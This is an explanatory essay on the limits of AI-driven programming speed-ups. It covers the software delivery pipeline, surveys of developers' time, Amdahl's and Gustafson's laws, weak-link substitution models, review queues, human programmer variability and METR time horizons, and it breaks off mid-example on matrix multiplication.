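# How far AI can speed up programming: the limits set by people, testing and integration

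## The steps from a request to working software, and where the time goes

Software development turns a request for new behaviour into a program that people can use. AI systems can now do much of the work of writing code, the instructions a computer carries out. But people also decide what to build, check one another's changes, test them, deliver them to users and repair what breaks. The gain from having an AI write the code therefore depends on how good and fast the AI is, and on how much of the work and delay came from writing code.

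A human-level programmer is an AI system that does programming work about as well as a competent professional, someone an ordinary software company would be content to hire. The definition sets a standard for the quality of the work but not for its speed or price, so a human-level programmer might take an afternoon or ninety seconds to finish a task. It also covers only programming. A system could meet it without knowing which features a shop's customers want or having the authority to approve them.

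### One small change from request to use

Suppose the support staff of an online shop want to filter the order page by date. One of them writes a two-line request, which takes a few minutes. The request then waits on a list for the next planning meeting, and stays there until a product manager (the person who decides what the team works on) judges it more useful than the other forty items.

The next step is design, and even a date filter requires some decisions. The developer needs to know whether "date" means the day the customer paid or the day the parcel left, and which time zone to use if the warehouse and the customer are in different ones. The answers depend on how staff will use the filter. The developer can't work that out alone and has to wait for someone in support or the warehouse to reply.

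Then a developer writes the feature. She finds the code that draws the page and the database query behind it, changes both, and adds automated tests, which are small programs that check, for instance, that a search for March returns no orders from April. One Microsoft developer said in a 2023 survey by Khemka and Houck, *Toward Effective AI Support for Developers*, that testing can take as long as building the feature. She saves her work as commits, which are recorded sets of changes to the codebase (all of the shop's source code). When she is satisfied, she opens a pull request, a proposal to merge her change into the shared codebase that others can inspect. Up to this point, the delay comes from her own attention, much of which goes to reading old code before she types anything.

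The pull request starts continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests each change against the shared codebase. Building means turning source code into a program that runs. This step takes perhaps twenty minutes and needs no one's attention unless a test fails. Some tests fail at random, and then a person has to notice and restart them.

In code review, someone other than the author inspects a proposed change before it goes into the shared codebase. A colleague might need half an hour to review the date filter, but he has his own work and won't get to it until tomorrow. He asks a question, she answers, and he approves the change. Merging then takes seconds, or longer if someone else has changed the same lines in the meantime.

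The support staff can't use the merged code until it is in a release, a packaged version of the software that the company makes available to its users. Some companies release many times a day, but this shop releases on Tuesdays, so the code again has to wait for a scheduled day. Releasing also takes labour. In *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) surveyed developers at Microsoft, who wanted to be rid of manual steps such as validation checks and release notes.

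After the release, staff start using the filter, and within a week one of them finds that it loses orders placed just before midnight. That becomes a new request. Khemka and Houck repeat an older estimate that maintenance takes up 60–70% of the software life cycle. The figure is second-hand, but it gives an idea of how often software already in use leads to new requests.

The table puts invented but plausible numbers on the example.

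| Step | People's work (hours) | Time elapsed (working days) | Main wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 0.5 | 4 | the next planning meeting |
| Design | 1.5 | 1 | someone who knows how staff will use it |
| Writing, with tests | 3 | 1 | the developer's attention |
| Build and automated tests | 0 | under 0.1 | a machine |
| Review and merging | 1 | 1 | a colleague's attention |
| Release | 0.5 | 3 | the Tuesday release |
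| Total | 6.5 | about 10 | |

Writing the code takes nearly half of the labour and a tenth of the elapsed time. Both fractions would be higher for a large feature, where writing might take weeks, but there is no reason to expect them to be equal.

### How developers spend their days

Most of the detailed data on working time come from one company, Microsoft. For *Today was a Good Day*, Meyer, Barr and colleagues gathered 5,971 responses from professional developers there about how they had spent their time at work. Russo, Hanel and colleagues (2021), in *Satisfaction and Performance of Software Developers during Enforced Work from Home*, reprint the shares for a typical day: 17% coding, 15% meetings, 14% bug fixing, 10% email, 8% testing, 5% code review, and nine other items. (Their running text gives 15% for coding, but the fifteen activities add up to 100% only with 17%.) Thomas Zimmermann,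 who worked on the Microsoft study, said on a Microsoft Research podcast (2019) that developers spent 96 minutes writing code on a good day and 66 on a bad one.

This average day is somewhat artificial, because developers' workdays vary. According to a summary in the newsletter DX, Meyer and colleagues found six types of workday in the responses, including coding days, bug-fixing days and meeting days. Writing code faster would greatly change coding days but have little effect on meeting days.

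Kumar and colleagues ran a similar survey at Microsoft in June and July 2024. They asked developers how many hours they had spent on each of sixteen activities over the last five workdays, and how they would prefer to divide their time. Coding took about 11% of the actual week, compared with 20% of the ideal one. Communication and meetings took about 12%, debugging 9%, designing systems 6% and code review 5%.

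The 11% is probably too low as an average. The five largest shares total only 43%, which would leave eleven smaller activities, at roughly 5% each or less, to fill the other 57% of the week. Kumar and colleagues present the data as box plots, so the figures are likely medians. When a few people code all week and many hardly code at all, the median is lower than the mean. Only 484 of the 6,000 developers they invited completed the survey, which took place during a security push at Microsoft.

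There is some evidence from outside Microsoft. In April and May 2020, Russo and colleagues asked 192 software engineers, mostly in Europe and the United States, about the fifteen activities from the older study. Coding took 18% of their time in the first round and 20% in the second. They were working from home during a lockdown, but the order of the activities was similar to that at Microsoft.

Estimates of the time developers spend "coding" run from about 15% to a third or more, and differences in what counts as coding can produce this range on their own. In a typical day at Microsoft, coding alone takes 17% of the time, or 31% with bug fixing and 39% with testing as well. Adding code review, specification and documentation brings the total to 48%, which matches Zimmermann's remark that developers spend about half the day on development. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a finding of over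 60% for coding in a broad sense that includes debugging and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

Other studies instead measure how much time developers spend understanding code. *Source Code Comprehension* (2023) describes a field study of 78 professionals at two Chinese IT companies, who spent about 58% of their time this way. That figure overlaps with the time spent on coding and bug fixing, since both involve understanding code. Our developer may have spent two of her three hours on the date filter finding out how the order page works.

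The 15% of the day that developers spend writing code is too low a limit on what AI can do for software, because a human-level AI programmer would also read, debug and test code. Including those tasks brings the share nearer to 40% on the older Microsoft data. Such a system might also reduce the meetings and emails that developers need only to coordinate with one another.

There is still little good data on how developers divide their time now that they have coding agents, AI systems that edit files, run programs and tests, and correct their own work. *EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Microsoft measures productivity, reports that new code takes up 15% of the day, or 25–30% with testing and debugging included, but these figures come from earlier research. Microsoft's shorter account of the same work lists operations, maintenance, meetings, compliance and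 planning as the rest of the day, without giving a share for each. METR, an organisation that studies AI capabilities, asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how they divided their time, but published its results without analysing those answers.

Developers now also spend time managing output from AI, which the older surveys did not list as a separate activity. Half of the developers in a 2026 survey by the software company Atlassian spend at least four hours a week on it, or at least a tenth of a forty-hour week, according to ITPro's *‘Speeding up coding alone won’t translate into business outcomes’*. Half also complained of losing too much time to meetings and to finding information. Atlassian sells software for organising such work, so it has an interest in the complaint, though the older Microsoft figures suggest the same.

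All of these studies measure developers' working time, so none shows how long a finished change waited in a queue while its developer worked on something else.

### Four meanings of "faster"

A speed-up is the factor by which time falls or output rises compared with doing the same work without AI. The term is ambiguous unless the measure is specified, because "faster" can refer to hours of labour per task, elapsed time from request to use, throughput (the number of finished pieces of work per unit of time), or the value of the output.

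If an AI writes the date filter and the developer spends twenty minutes instructing it and reviewing the result, the labour falls from 6.5 hours to about 3.8, a speed-up of 1.7. The change is ready for release a day sooner, for example on Thursday instead of Friday. But the shop releases on Tuesday, so the support staff get the filter on the same day as before.

If the shop instead starts releasing daily and changes nothing else, the filter arrives two or three days earlier but takes just as much work to build.

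Throughput can change differently from both. Say the team normally finishes one such change a day, with ten under way at once, and AI now lets it write five a day, while colleagues can review only two. The team finishes two a day, so throughput has doubled. But three more changes join the queue every day, and after two weeks a new one must wait fifteen working days for review alone. Review has become the bottleneck, the step whose limited capacity sets the pace of the whole process, and the time from request to use has more than doubled. An exact formula, which follows from the shares of time in the table, gives the gain possible from speeding up a single step.

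At Microsoft, Houck and colleagues measure speed mainly by the time from first planning to when customers have the feature. They also count pull requests, but not as a measure of speed, because the count leaves out everything before the first commit and after the merge. They caution against relying on it with an example from early 2020, when pull requests per developer rose by more than 20% in the first two months of compulsory remote work and 78% of developers reported burnout. Developers may have spent fewer hours on each change or worked longer days. The count alone doesn't show which, but the burnout gives reason to suspect longer days.

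Value is the hardest to measure. If filters become quick to build, the team may add five more, such as by postcode or by courier, that nobody had thought worth three hours. Output would be six times higher, but the support staff would be only slightly better off. METR gives the example of a researcher who has AI build an interactive dashboard for her data. It would have taken much longer without AI, but it isn't that important to the project. In METR's survey, the median respondent reported doing tasks 3 times as fast with AI, while the median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording of the question. METR doubts the size of both effects. It used a convenience sample, only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and developers in its own earlier trial had overestimated the time AI saved them by 40 percentage points. The gap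 between the two answers is more credible than either number, because METR had predicted it from people's tendency to shift towards tasks that have become quicker.

### The worker and the process

If an AI at least as good as a competent professional replaced the programmer and nothing else changed, the company would still plan every fortnight, a colleague would still review the code the next day, and the release would still be on Tuesday. The date filter would cost less but arrive on the same day as before. However, companies chose those routines when programming was slow and expensive, and they can choose others. They can plan more often, release on every merge, or drop review for changes that can do little harm.

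The two kinds of improvement also reinforce each other. A company may release only on Tuesdays because it has too few tests to catch bad changes, and writing tests is programming. One developer in Kumar and colleagues' survey wanted AI to create all the missing acceptance tests for his team's system (tests that check whether the software still does what its users need), because without them any attempt to improve the code was "a risky venture". A cheap AI programmer could write those tests, and the company might then dare to release every day, though its managers would still have to decide to do so.

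## Why speeding up one step has a ceiling

If a team speeds up one step of its work and leaves the others alone, the whole can never take less time than the other steps do. Computer designers know this as Amdahl's law. Let p be the share of the original time that the step took, and s the factor by which it gets faster. The other steps still take 1 − p and the faster step takes p/s, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

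Suppose coding takes 30% of the time on a project and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then takes 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73 of the old time, a speed-up of 1.37. Even if coding took no time, the other 0.7 would remain, so the speed-up would be at most 1.43.

| Coding's share of the time | Coding 2 times faster | 10 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.08 | 1.16 | 1.18 |
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
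| 40% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.50 |

The share of the work that AI speeds up matters more than how much faster that share gets. Doubling the pace of 60% of the work saves as much time as making 30% of it instantaneous. An AI that also debugs and tests is therefore much more useful than one that only writes code, even if it speeds up all three tasks only modestly.

Coding's share must also be measured against the total one wants to reduce, whether that is labour or elapsed time. For the date filter, infinitely fast coding could cut the labour by a factor of 1.86 but the time until the support staff get it by only 1.11, because coding took a much smaller share of the elapsed time than of the labour.

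Amdahl (1967), then an engineer at IBM, was arguing about hardware, and his paper contains no equations. Other designers wanted to build faster computers by joining many processors together. Amdahl replied that about 40% of the instructions in real programs were housekeeping (organising the data), which seemed to need to run in sequence. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve that share, but that cutting it to a third of its size was highly improbable. A 20% share would limit the speedup to 5 times and a 13% share to 7.5 times, so he estimated that extra processors could raise throughput at most five to seven times. He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential processing improved by nearly as much.

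### When the amount of work grows

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physics simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors. The part that had to run in sequence took 0.4% to 0.8% of the time, so Amdahl's law would have allowed speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200. But *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021.

He got these figures by letting the problem grow. Scientists with a faster machine rarely run the same simulation in less time. They choose a finer grid or more time steps, until the run takes about as long as they are willing to wait. The sequential parts, such as loading the program, don't grow with the grid. If p′ is the share of the new, larger run that goes to the parallel part, and N is the number of processors, then

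scaled speed-up = (1 − p′) + p′N

If a developer still spends 30% of her week coding but now codes ten times as fast, Gustafson's formula gives 0.7 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7, meaning she does in one week what would have taken 3.7 weeks without AI. Amdahl's law also gives 3.7 if p is coding's share of the time this larger amount of work would have taken without AI, which is 81%. The two formulas are compatible because Amdahl's gives the time saved on a fixed amount of work, while Gustafson's gives the extra work done in a fixed time.

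The larger figure, 3.7, applies to software only to the extent that the other steps don't grow along with the code. Sometimes they hardly grow. Once the shop has settled what "date" means, an AI can write a thousand tests for the filter instead of ten, or three versions for the support staff to try, without another planning meeting. But five more filters need five more requests, reviews and rounds of bug reports. If everything else grows in proportion to the code, the developer's speedup is again only 1.37. The 3.7 figure also measures the amount of work done, not its value.

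### How much of a gain reaches the next step

Real cases fall between these two, because extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) gives a formula with a parameter for how much it can do so. The paper treats software production as a chain from lines of code to files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases, with each stage built from the one before. At each step, someone combines the previous step's output with further work, such as review, coordination or design.

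Let x be the amount that arrives, e the effort at this step and y the output. Then

y = [αx^ρ + (1 − α)e^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The parameter α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of x relative to e. The important parameter is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, each input limits the other, so extra code does little for a team short of reviewers, but when σ is above 1, plentiful code can mostly replace the missing effort. The parameter ρ is σ rewritten to shorten the algebra.

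Now let AI multiply x by a factor A while e stays the same. The new output is [αA^ρx^ρ + (1 − α)e^ρ]^(1/ρ). Divide this by the old output, and write θ for the fraction αx^ρ / (αx^ρ + (1 − α)e^ρ). Everything else cancels, leaving the factor by which output rises:

gain = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

θ also has a direct meaning. If 1% more code arrives, output rises by about θ%, so θ measures how heavily the step leans on the code it receives. At σ = 1, where ρ is zero and the formula breaks down, the gain becomes A^θ.

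When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so A^ρ shrinks towards zero as A grows. With unlimited code, only the second term is left, so the gain cannot exceed (1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)). The next table gives this limit for θ = 0.5.

| σ | Gain from 2 times the code | From 10 times | From unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.39 | 2.55 | 8 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | no limit |
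| 2 | 1.46 | 4.33 | no limit |

The value of σ makes little difference when the amount of code doubles, but when it rises tenfold, the overall gain could be a quarter or more than four times, depending on σ. Without a good estimate of σ, the effects of small improvements in coding are therefore a poor guide to the effects of large ones. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at about 0.25, using data on developers who use GitHub.

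At σ = 0.5 the formula becomes 1 / ((1 − θ) + θ/A), which is Amdahl's law with θ for p and A for s, but the two rest on different assumptions. Applied to a developer's week, Amdahl's law assumes that every feature needs fixed amounts of coding and other work, and that she spends the hours she saves on the other work. Demirer and colleagues hold the effort at later steps fixed, which they admit is a significant simplification, since developers will in practice shift their time between steps. If every feature needs fixed amounts of each kind of work and developers can't shift their time, σ is close to zero and there is no gain, because ten times the code with the same hours of review produces the same number of features.

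Letting people move to other steps raises the ceiling. Once code is unlimited and takes no one's time, output at σ below 1 depends only on the effort at the next step. A developer who used to spend half her time coding can now double that effort, which doubles every finite limit in the table, from 1.26 to 2.52 at σ = 0.25 and from 2 to 4 at σ = 0.5. This assumes she is as good at the other work as the people already doing it, which is more plausible for review than for negotiating with a customer.

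METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* accounts for this shift of time. It calculates that researchers who produce eight times as much code achieve about 2.83 times as much overall, to within 3%, for any σ from 0.5 to 2. At low σ, researchers shift time away from coding, so producing eight times the code requires each hour of coding to become more than eight times as productive. The freed hours make up for the tighter limit. The figure 2.83 is the square root of 8, which at σ = 1 corresponds to spending half the time on coding. On that basis, each hour of coding would have to produce about 23 times as much code at σ = 0.5, but only 5 times as much at σ = 2.

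σ cancels out only when the calculation starts from the amount of code produced. If it starts from an eightfold speed-up per hour of coding, the same model gives an overall gain of 2.2 at σ = 0.5 and 4.5 at σ = 2.

### Gains near the end of the chain

Each step's output is the next step's input, so the formula applies again at each later step and the gain shrinks each time. With θ and σ both at 0.5, a tenfold gain in writing code falls to 1.82 after one step, 1.29 after two, 1.13 after three and 1.03 after five. A twofold gain two steps from the end still raises final output by a factor of 1.14. A smaller improvement late in the process can therefore increase final output more than a much larger one at the beginning.

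When σ is below 1, most of the loss comes at the first step after the improvement, as it does here. That step receives far more than it can use, while later steps receive only slightly more than they can use.

In Demirer and colleagues' model, a tool that suggests code as the developer types acts five steps before release. An agent that opens its own pull requests acts only two steps before, so it would get more software released even if it were no better at writing code.

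Economists call production of this kind a weak-link process, after the chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) models production in which a mistake in any of several tasks spoils the result. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because one component, its O-rings, failed, according to the encyclopedia entry *O-Ring Theory*.

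The ceiling applies to quality as well as speed. If a product needs ten tasks and people get each one right 90% of the time, 35% of the products are sound. Perfecting one task raises that to 39%, a gain of 4 percentage points. If people already got the other nine tasks right 99% of the time, perfecting the same task would raise the share from 82% to 91%, a gain of 9 points. So a flawless AI programmer is worth more to a company that already handles requirements and releases well.

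Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, extended the idea from single products to whole economies. His *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* (2011) showed that a problem at any point in a production chain can cut output substantially when the inputs are complements (low σ). Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) applies this to AI and argues that growth will speed up only once the vast majority of weak links have been automated. Demirer and colleagues point out that their limit at σ = 0.5 matches one Jones derives, in which fully automating tasks that account for a given share of spending raises output by at most a factor of 1 / (1 − share). For a share of 30%, that factor is again 1.43.

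### Waiting lines

In all of these formulas, faster coding is at worst useless. Once changes have to queue for someone's attention, it can make things slower.

Suppose one reviewer can handle 10 changes a day on average, and changes arrive at random. In the simplest model of queueing theory, the time a review takes also varies at random, with many short reviews and a few long ones. Write W for the average time from a change's arrival to the end of its review. If L changes are in the system on average, a new one has to wait for L reviews and then for its own, so W = (L + 1) / capacity. L is also the number of arrivals per day multiplied by the days each one stays, or arrivals × W. Substituting one equation into the other gives

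W = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

At 8 arrivals a day, a change takes half a day on average to get through review, and only a tenth of a day of that is the review itself. At 9.5 arrivals it takes two days, so a 19% increase in arrivals makes each change take four times as long. If developers saved half a day on writing each change, they have lost a day and a half in review. At 11 arrivals there is no stable average, because the backlog grows by one change a day.

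The wait rises so steeply because a reviewer can't use a quiet morning's idle time to review changes that arrive in the afternoon. The closer he is to full capacity, the fewer quiet periods he has to clear the backlog from busy ones. Reducing the variation helps. If every review took exactly the same time, the averages would be 0.3 days at 8 arrivals and 1.05 days at 9.5. If changes also arrived at regular intervals, one every 50 minutes with each review taking 48, none would have to wait for the reviewer.

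Because delays rise steeply as reviewers near their limit, small improvements in review are valuable. If the reviewer who receives 9.5 changes a day could handle 12 instead of 10, the average time for a change to wait and be reviewed would fall from 2 days to 0.4. A team near its review limit gains more from faster review than from any further speed-up in coding.

Real reviewers don't work at a constant pace. They may skim when the queue is long, and developers may hold back changes or find another reviewer. The model therefore shows the pressure on reviewers and developers but doesn't predict the delay.

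### What moves the ceiling

Amdahl accepted that designers of sequential computers had overcome one obstacle after another, but he added of these obstacles, "If it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks." His law assumes that the other steps stay the same, as do most of the results above. That assumption is reasonable for a company's first months with a coding tool, but it is a weak basis for predicting what happens once AI systems can also review, test and plan.

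When several steps change, the new total is the sum of their new times. If coding takes 30% of the time and becomes ten times faster, and everything else becomes twice as fast, the total falls to 0.03 + 0.35 = 0.38 of the original time. That is a speed-up of 2.6, compared with 1.37 from faster coding alone. Dropping an approval that took 10% of the time would also raise the ceiling with instant coding from 1.43 to 1.67. But even with instant coding, making the whole process ten times faster would require the company to cut the other steps from 70% of the original time to 10%.

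AI can also lower the ceiling by adding work to other steps. Suppose review takes 5% of the original time, and that time triples because the AI's code is longer or less familiar to reviewers. The tenfold gain in coding speed then makes the whole process 1.20 times as fast, instead of 1.37 times.

Amdahl's law treats steps as separate, but some of the time goes into hand-offs between them. According to *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), the benefit of automating a step depends on whether AI can also do the adjacent steps in the same block of work. An AI that writes code but can't run the tests has to give the work back to a person, who must find out what it did. An AI that can do both avoids this hand-off. The gains may therefore stay small through several generations of AI, then jump when AI becomes reliable enough to handle a whole run of steps. Adding up the gains from each step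 separately would miss this jump.

Similar doubts apply to the forecasts for the whole economy. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model tasks as weak links. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that their model assumes a fixed set of tasks necessary for production. Its author expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario that Jones considers, mainly because he thinks general-purpose AI will leave fewer weak links. The weak-link formulas can't resolve this disagreement, because the list of remaining human tasks is one of their inputs.

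In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) gives a reason why people might still have to do some of the work. Liang adapts Amdahl's law by treating human judgement as the sequential part. A task consists of many decisions, and for a certain fraction of them the AI can't tell what the person wants. Someone has to specify those decisions and check and correct the results. Liang concludes that human effort stays proportional to the size of the task, however good the AI becomes.

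The proportionality follows from the assumptions, as Liang says, and it allows very large speed-ups. In Liang's simulations, human effort per decision fell from 1.05 units when the AI could infer none of what the person wanted to 0.15 when it could infer 90%, and to 0.06 at 99%. Effort fell by a factor of 17, but the total still grew in exact proportion to the size of the task. Checking the output accounted for 0.05 of the remaining 0.06 units, an amount Liang had set as a constant. Liang accepts that automated tests or formal proofs could stop the total checking effort from growing with the task.

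## How far a programmer could surpass people

Amdahl's law limits how much the whole process can gain from faster programming, but not how fast programming itself could become. An AI system could outperform a competent professional by reading and writing faster, working longer hours, remembering more of the codebase, knowing more languages and tools, or being more skilled. It could also write programs that run better than those people write.

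### Reading, writing and waiting

A language model can write much faster than a developer can type, but typing is only part of the work. If a developer types 40 words a minute and a model writes 40 words a second, the model is 60 times faster. These are round numbers chosen only to show the scale. If the date filter and its tests came to 800 words, the developer could have typed them in 20 minutes, but she took three hours, so instant typing would have saved her only a ninth of her time.

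Reading matters more. If she reads code at 200 words a minute, she would need 21 working weeks to read a codebase of ten million words, while a model reading 2,000 words a second would need less than an hour and a half. In practice, she would look for the few files that matter. Even so, the professionals in the Chinese field study spent about 58% of their time understanding code, so removing all of that work would make them 2.4 times as fast.

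When reading, thinking and typing take almost no time, the programmer mostly waits for the computer. *Coding Intelligence Asymptotics* (2025), an essay about a world with unlimited coding ability, suggests that the limit might be compilation, the main part of the build. The essay also considers how long it takes to find a bug. If each test rules out half of the remaining code, a million lines need about 20 tests and a billion lines about 30. Few real bugs can be searched for so neatly, but even then, 20 tests that each need a twenty-minute build like the shop's take nearly seven hours, however quickly the AI decides where to look next. The AI could save time by writing a smaller test that runs in seconds, and writing that test is also programming.

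Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a case that illustrates the combined effect. A routine upgrade at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. In about two hours, Claude tried one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this work normally takes two to three days, so Claude was roughly 8 to 12 times as fast. That is far less than the ratio of typing speeds, probably in part because Claude had to wait for jobs to run. The case is also a single success chosen by the company that sells Claude.

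### Hours, memory and breadth

A week has 168 hours and a working week about 40, so an AI that never stops works 4.2 times as many hours as a person. Microsoft developers spent 39% of their day coding, fixing bugs and testing, and if only that time is counted, the factor is about 11. Longer hours cut the elapsed time but not the work in each task. The shop could have its date filter ready for review the next morning, but only if the AI can work through the night without going wrong.

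*Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the GPT-4 era, lists other advantages that need no extra intelligence. AI systems don't fall ill or play office politics, they may be able to share memories directly, and a team of them can copy the one member that knows some part of the project. The essay guesses that all this might make AI systems several times as productive as equally intelligent people.

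Memory helps most with changes that touch many parts of a codebase. A language model can take into account all the text in its context window, the amount it can process at once, while a person may have forgotten the first file by the twentieth. Ordinary editors can already list every place that uses a function, but the AI can also judge what each place needs. When the codebase is too big for the window, though, the AI has to search and take notes as people do.

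In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, partly because people struggle to keep so much unfamiliar code in their heads. That is about ten hours per fix, which is believable. But Anthropic gives these fixes as an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done, so they made its software more reliable but didn't save it four years of work.

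An AI with broad knowledge could choose the languages and tools that best suit a job, whereas teams usually build with the ones they already know, even when others would be better. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (Gu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case of COBOL, an old language with over 220 billion lines still in use and a shrinking number of people who can write it. Many companies would like to move to Java but find the job too large. An AI fluent in both languages would make the move cheaper, but it would still have to work out which business rules the old code follows and why, and the people who knew may have retired.

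### How much programmers differ

Skill is harder to quantify. One approach is to compare the best human programmers with the rest. The most famous estimate, 28 to 1, comes from an experiment in *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1968). It was designed to test whether programmers debug faster at a terminal than when they hand in a program and wait two hours for the result. Twelve experienced programmers each wrote two programs, one to evaluate algebraic equations and one to find the way through a maze, and debugged one under each condition. The slowest took 170 hours to debug the algebra program and the fastest took 6.

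These two programmers worked under different conditions. An article in Communications of the ACM quotes an earlier critic, Dickey, who pointed out that the slow one had used machine language with the two-hour delay, while the fast one had used a high-level language at a terminal. In *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, Prechelt (1999) found that the ratio falls to 14 to 1 among people who worked under the same condition, and to 9.5 to 1 when those who chose low-level code are also excluded.

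That is still about tenfold, and Construx's *Origins of 10X* argues that the tenfold claim survives the flaws in the experiment. Prechelt accepts the "order of magnitude" for these twelve people. He mainly objects to comparing the best with the worst, because larger groups tend to include slower people, which raises the ratio. He prefers to split a group into a faster and a slower half and compare the middle person of each. Across 61 tasks and 614 people, this ratio was typically about 2 to 1, though it was often higher for writing whole programs. Most of his subjects were students with similar training, so he warns that the gap may be wider at work. But he also cites a field study by DeMarco and Lister of 166 professionals at 35 organisations, which found a ratio of 1.9.

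The measured gap between programmers can vary several-fold within a single set of data, depending on which programmers are compared. In *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022), people who wrote the same program in Java took between 3.8 and 63 hours, a ratio of 17. The ratio was 2.55 between the 75th and 25th percentiles, and 3.7 between the 90th percentile and the median. The article concludes that good programmers are about four times as productive as average ones. However, if the 90th percentile is also one of hours worked, the 3.7 compares slow programmers with the median and is little evidence of how fast the best are.

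Nichols (2020), in *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity*, had better data because he could compare the same people across many tasks. He used records from Software Engineering Institute courses in which 494 programmers each wrote the same ten programs in C. On one program, the slowest person took 55 times as long as the fastest. Over all ten, individual total times ranged from 23% to 393% of the average, a ratio of 17, and half of the programmers were within a factor of 2 of one another.

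About half of the variation came from the same programmer doing better on some programs than on others. A typical programmer who ranked near the top on one program would rank in the bottom half on another, and 482 of the 494 programmers beat the average time at least once. Nichols found that a few very slow performances accounted for most of the range. The programs were small exercises with clear instructions, and half of the programmers had less than a year's experience, so the study is weak evidence about who can design a large system.

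### What the human range implies

An AI that only matched the best human programmers would bring a moderate gain. The fastest of the 494 people in Nichols's study needed 23% of the average effort, making that person 4.3 times as fast as average. The median programmer in the faster half is perhaps twice as fast as the median programmer in the slower half.

Greater consistency would speed up programming even without more skill. In Nichols's study, the time a programmer took relative to the group had a standard deviation that averaged 42% of that programmer's mean. An AI that always worked as fast as such a programmer on a good day, one standard deviation better than the mean, would need 58% of the time, a speed-up of 1.7. Current systems also have good and bad runs, so they don't get this gain automatically.

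None of this shows how far AI could surpass the best programmers. Human programmers have similar brains and learn in similar ways, so the differences between them can be small even if much better programming is possible. *Intermediate Superintelligence* contrasts multiplication, where computers beat everyone by an astronomical factor, with chess, where they nearly always win but mostly choose openings that people have used for decades. It raises the possibility that the advantage may shrink as problems become more open-ended, perhaps because good people are already close to the best possible performance, but leaves the question open. Part of its evidence was that AI could not yet handle sizable programs, which is no longer true.

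The same essay argues that differences in skill multiply. A weaker programmer may plan twice as many steps and take twice as long over each, so the project takes four times as long, or eight times with another layer of planning. If that is right, experiments on small tasks greatly understate what a better programmer could do on a large project, and the "superhuman coder" in some AI forecasts could be far better than any person.

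The data on people give this argument little support. Prechelt looked for larger differences on longer tasks and found none; if anything, the differences were smaller. In Nichols's study, the totals over ten programs varied less than the times for single programs, because good and bad days partly cancelled out. But the tasks in both studies took hours or days, so neither study could detect the effect of a bad early decision about how to organise a system, which can slow down everyone who works on it for years.

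### Where current systems stand

METR compares AI systems with people by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimating the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's time horizon. Anthropic reports horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model from spring 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

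METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The test has too few long tasks to show whether a model would fail at tasks of 20 hours or 200. Lower values are uncertain too. METR's January 2026 table gives Sonnet 3.7 a time horizon of an hour, and a correction in March cut the figures for recent models by up to a fifth.

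A model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds at half of the tasks that take a professional 12 hours, and it may finish them much sooner. This doesn't make it as reliable as a professional, because a company wouldn't be content with a developer who failed at half of these tasks. At 80% reliability the horizon is shorter, but Anthropic notes that the trend looks the same.

Claude's results in everyday use at Anthropic point in the same direction. Its success rate on the most open-ended tasks staff gave it reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, another Claude model judged the success, and staff presumably choose tasks they think Claude can do. On well-defined jobs that would take a person up to a day or two, then, the best systems of spring 2026 were close to a human-level programmer and often faster. METR's horizons don't yet show whether the same is true of projects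 that take a person weeks.

### How much faster a program could run

A better programmer may also write a better program. In the 1968 experiment, the maze programs all passed the same tests, but their running times ranged from 0.6 to 8 seconds, a ratio of 13 to 1.

Much larger gains are possible when nobody has tried to make a program fast. In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) asked what will make computers faster once chip components stop shrinking, the source of much past improvement. To show what better software can contribute, Leiserson and his co-author Schardl have both taught performance at MIT with the example of multiplying two square tables of numbers (matrices), each with 4,096 rows and columns. Every entry of the result needs 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, so the whole task takes about 137 billion operations.

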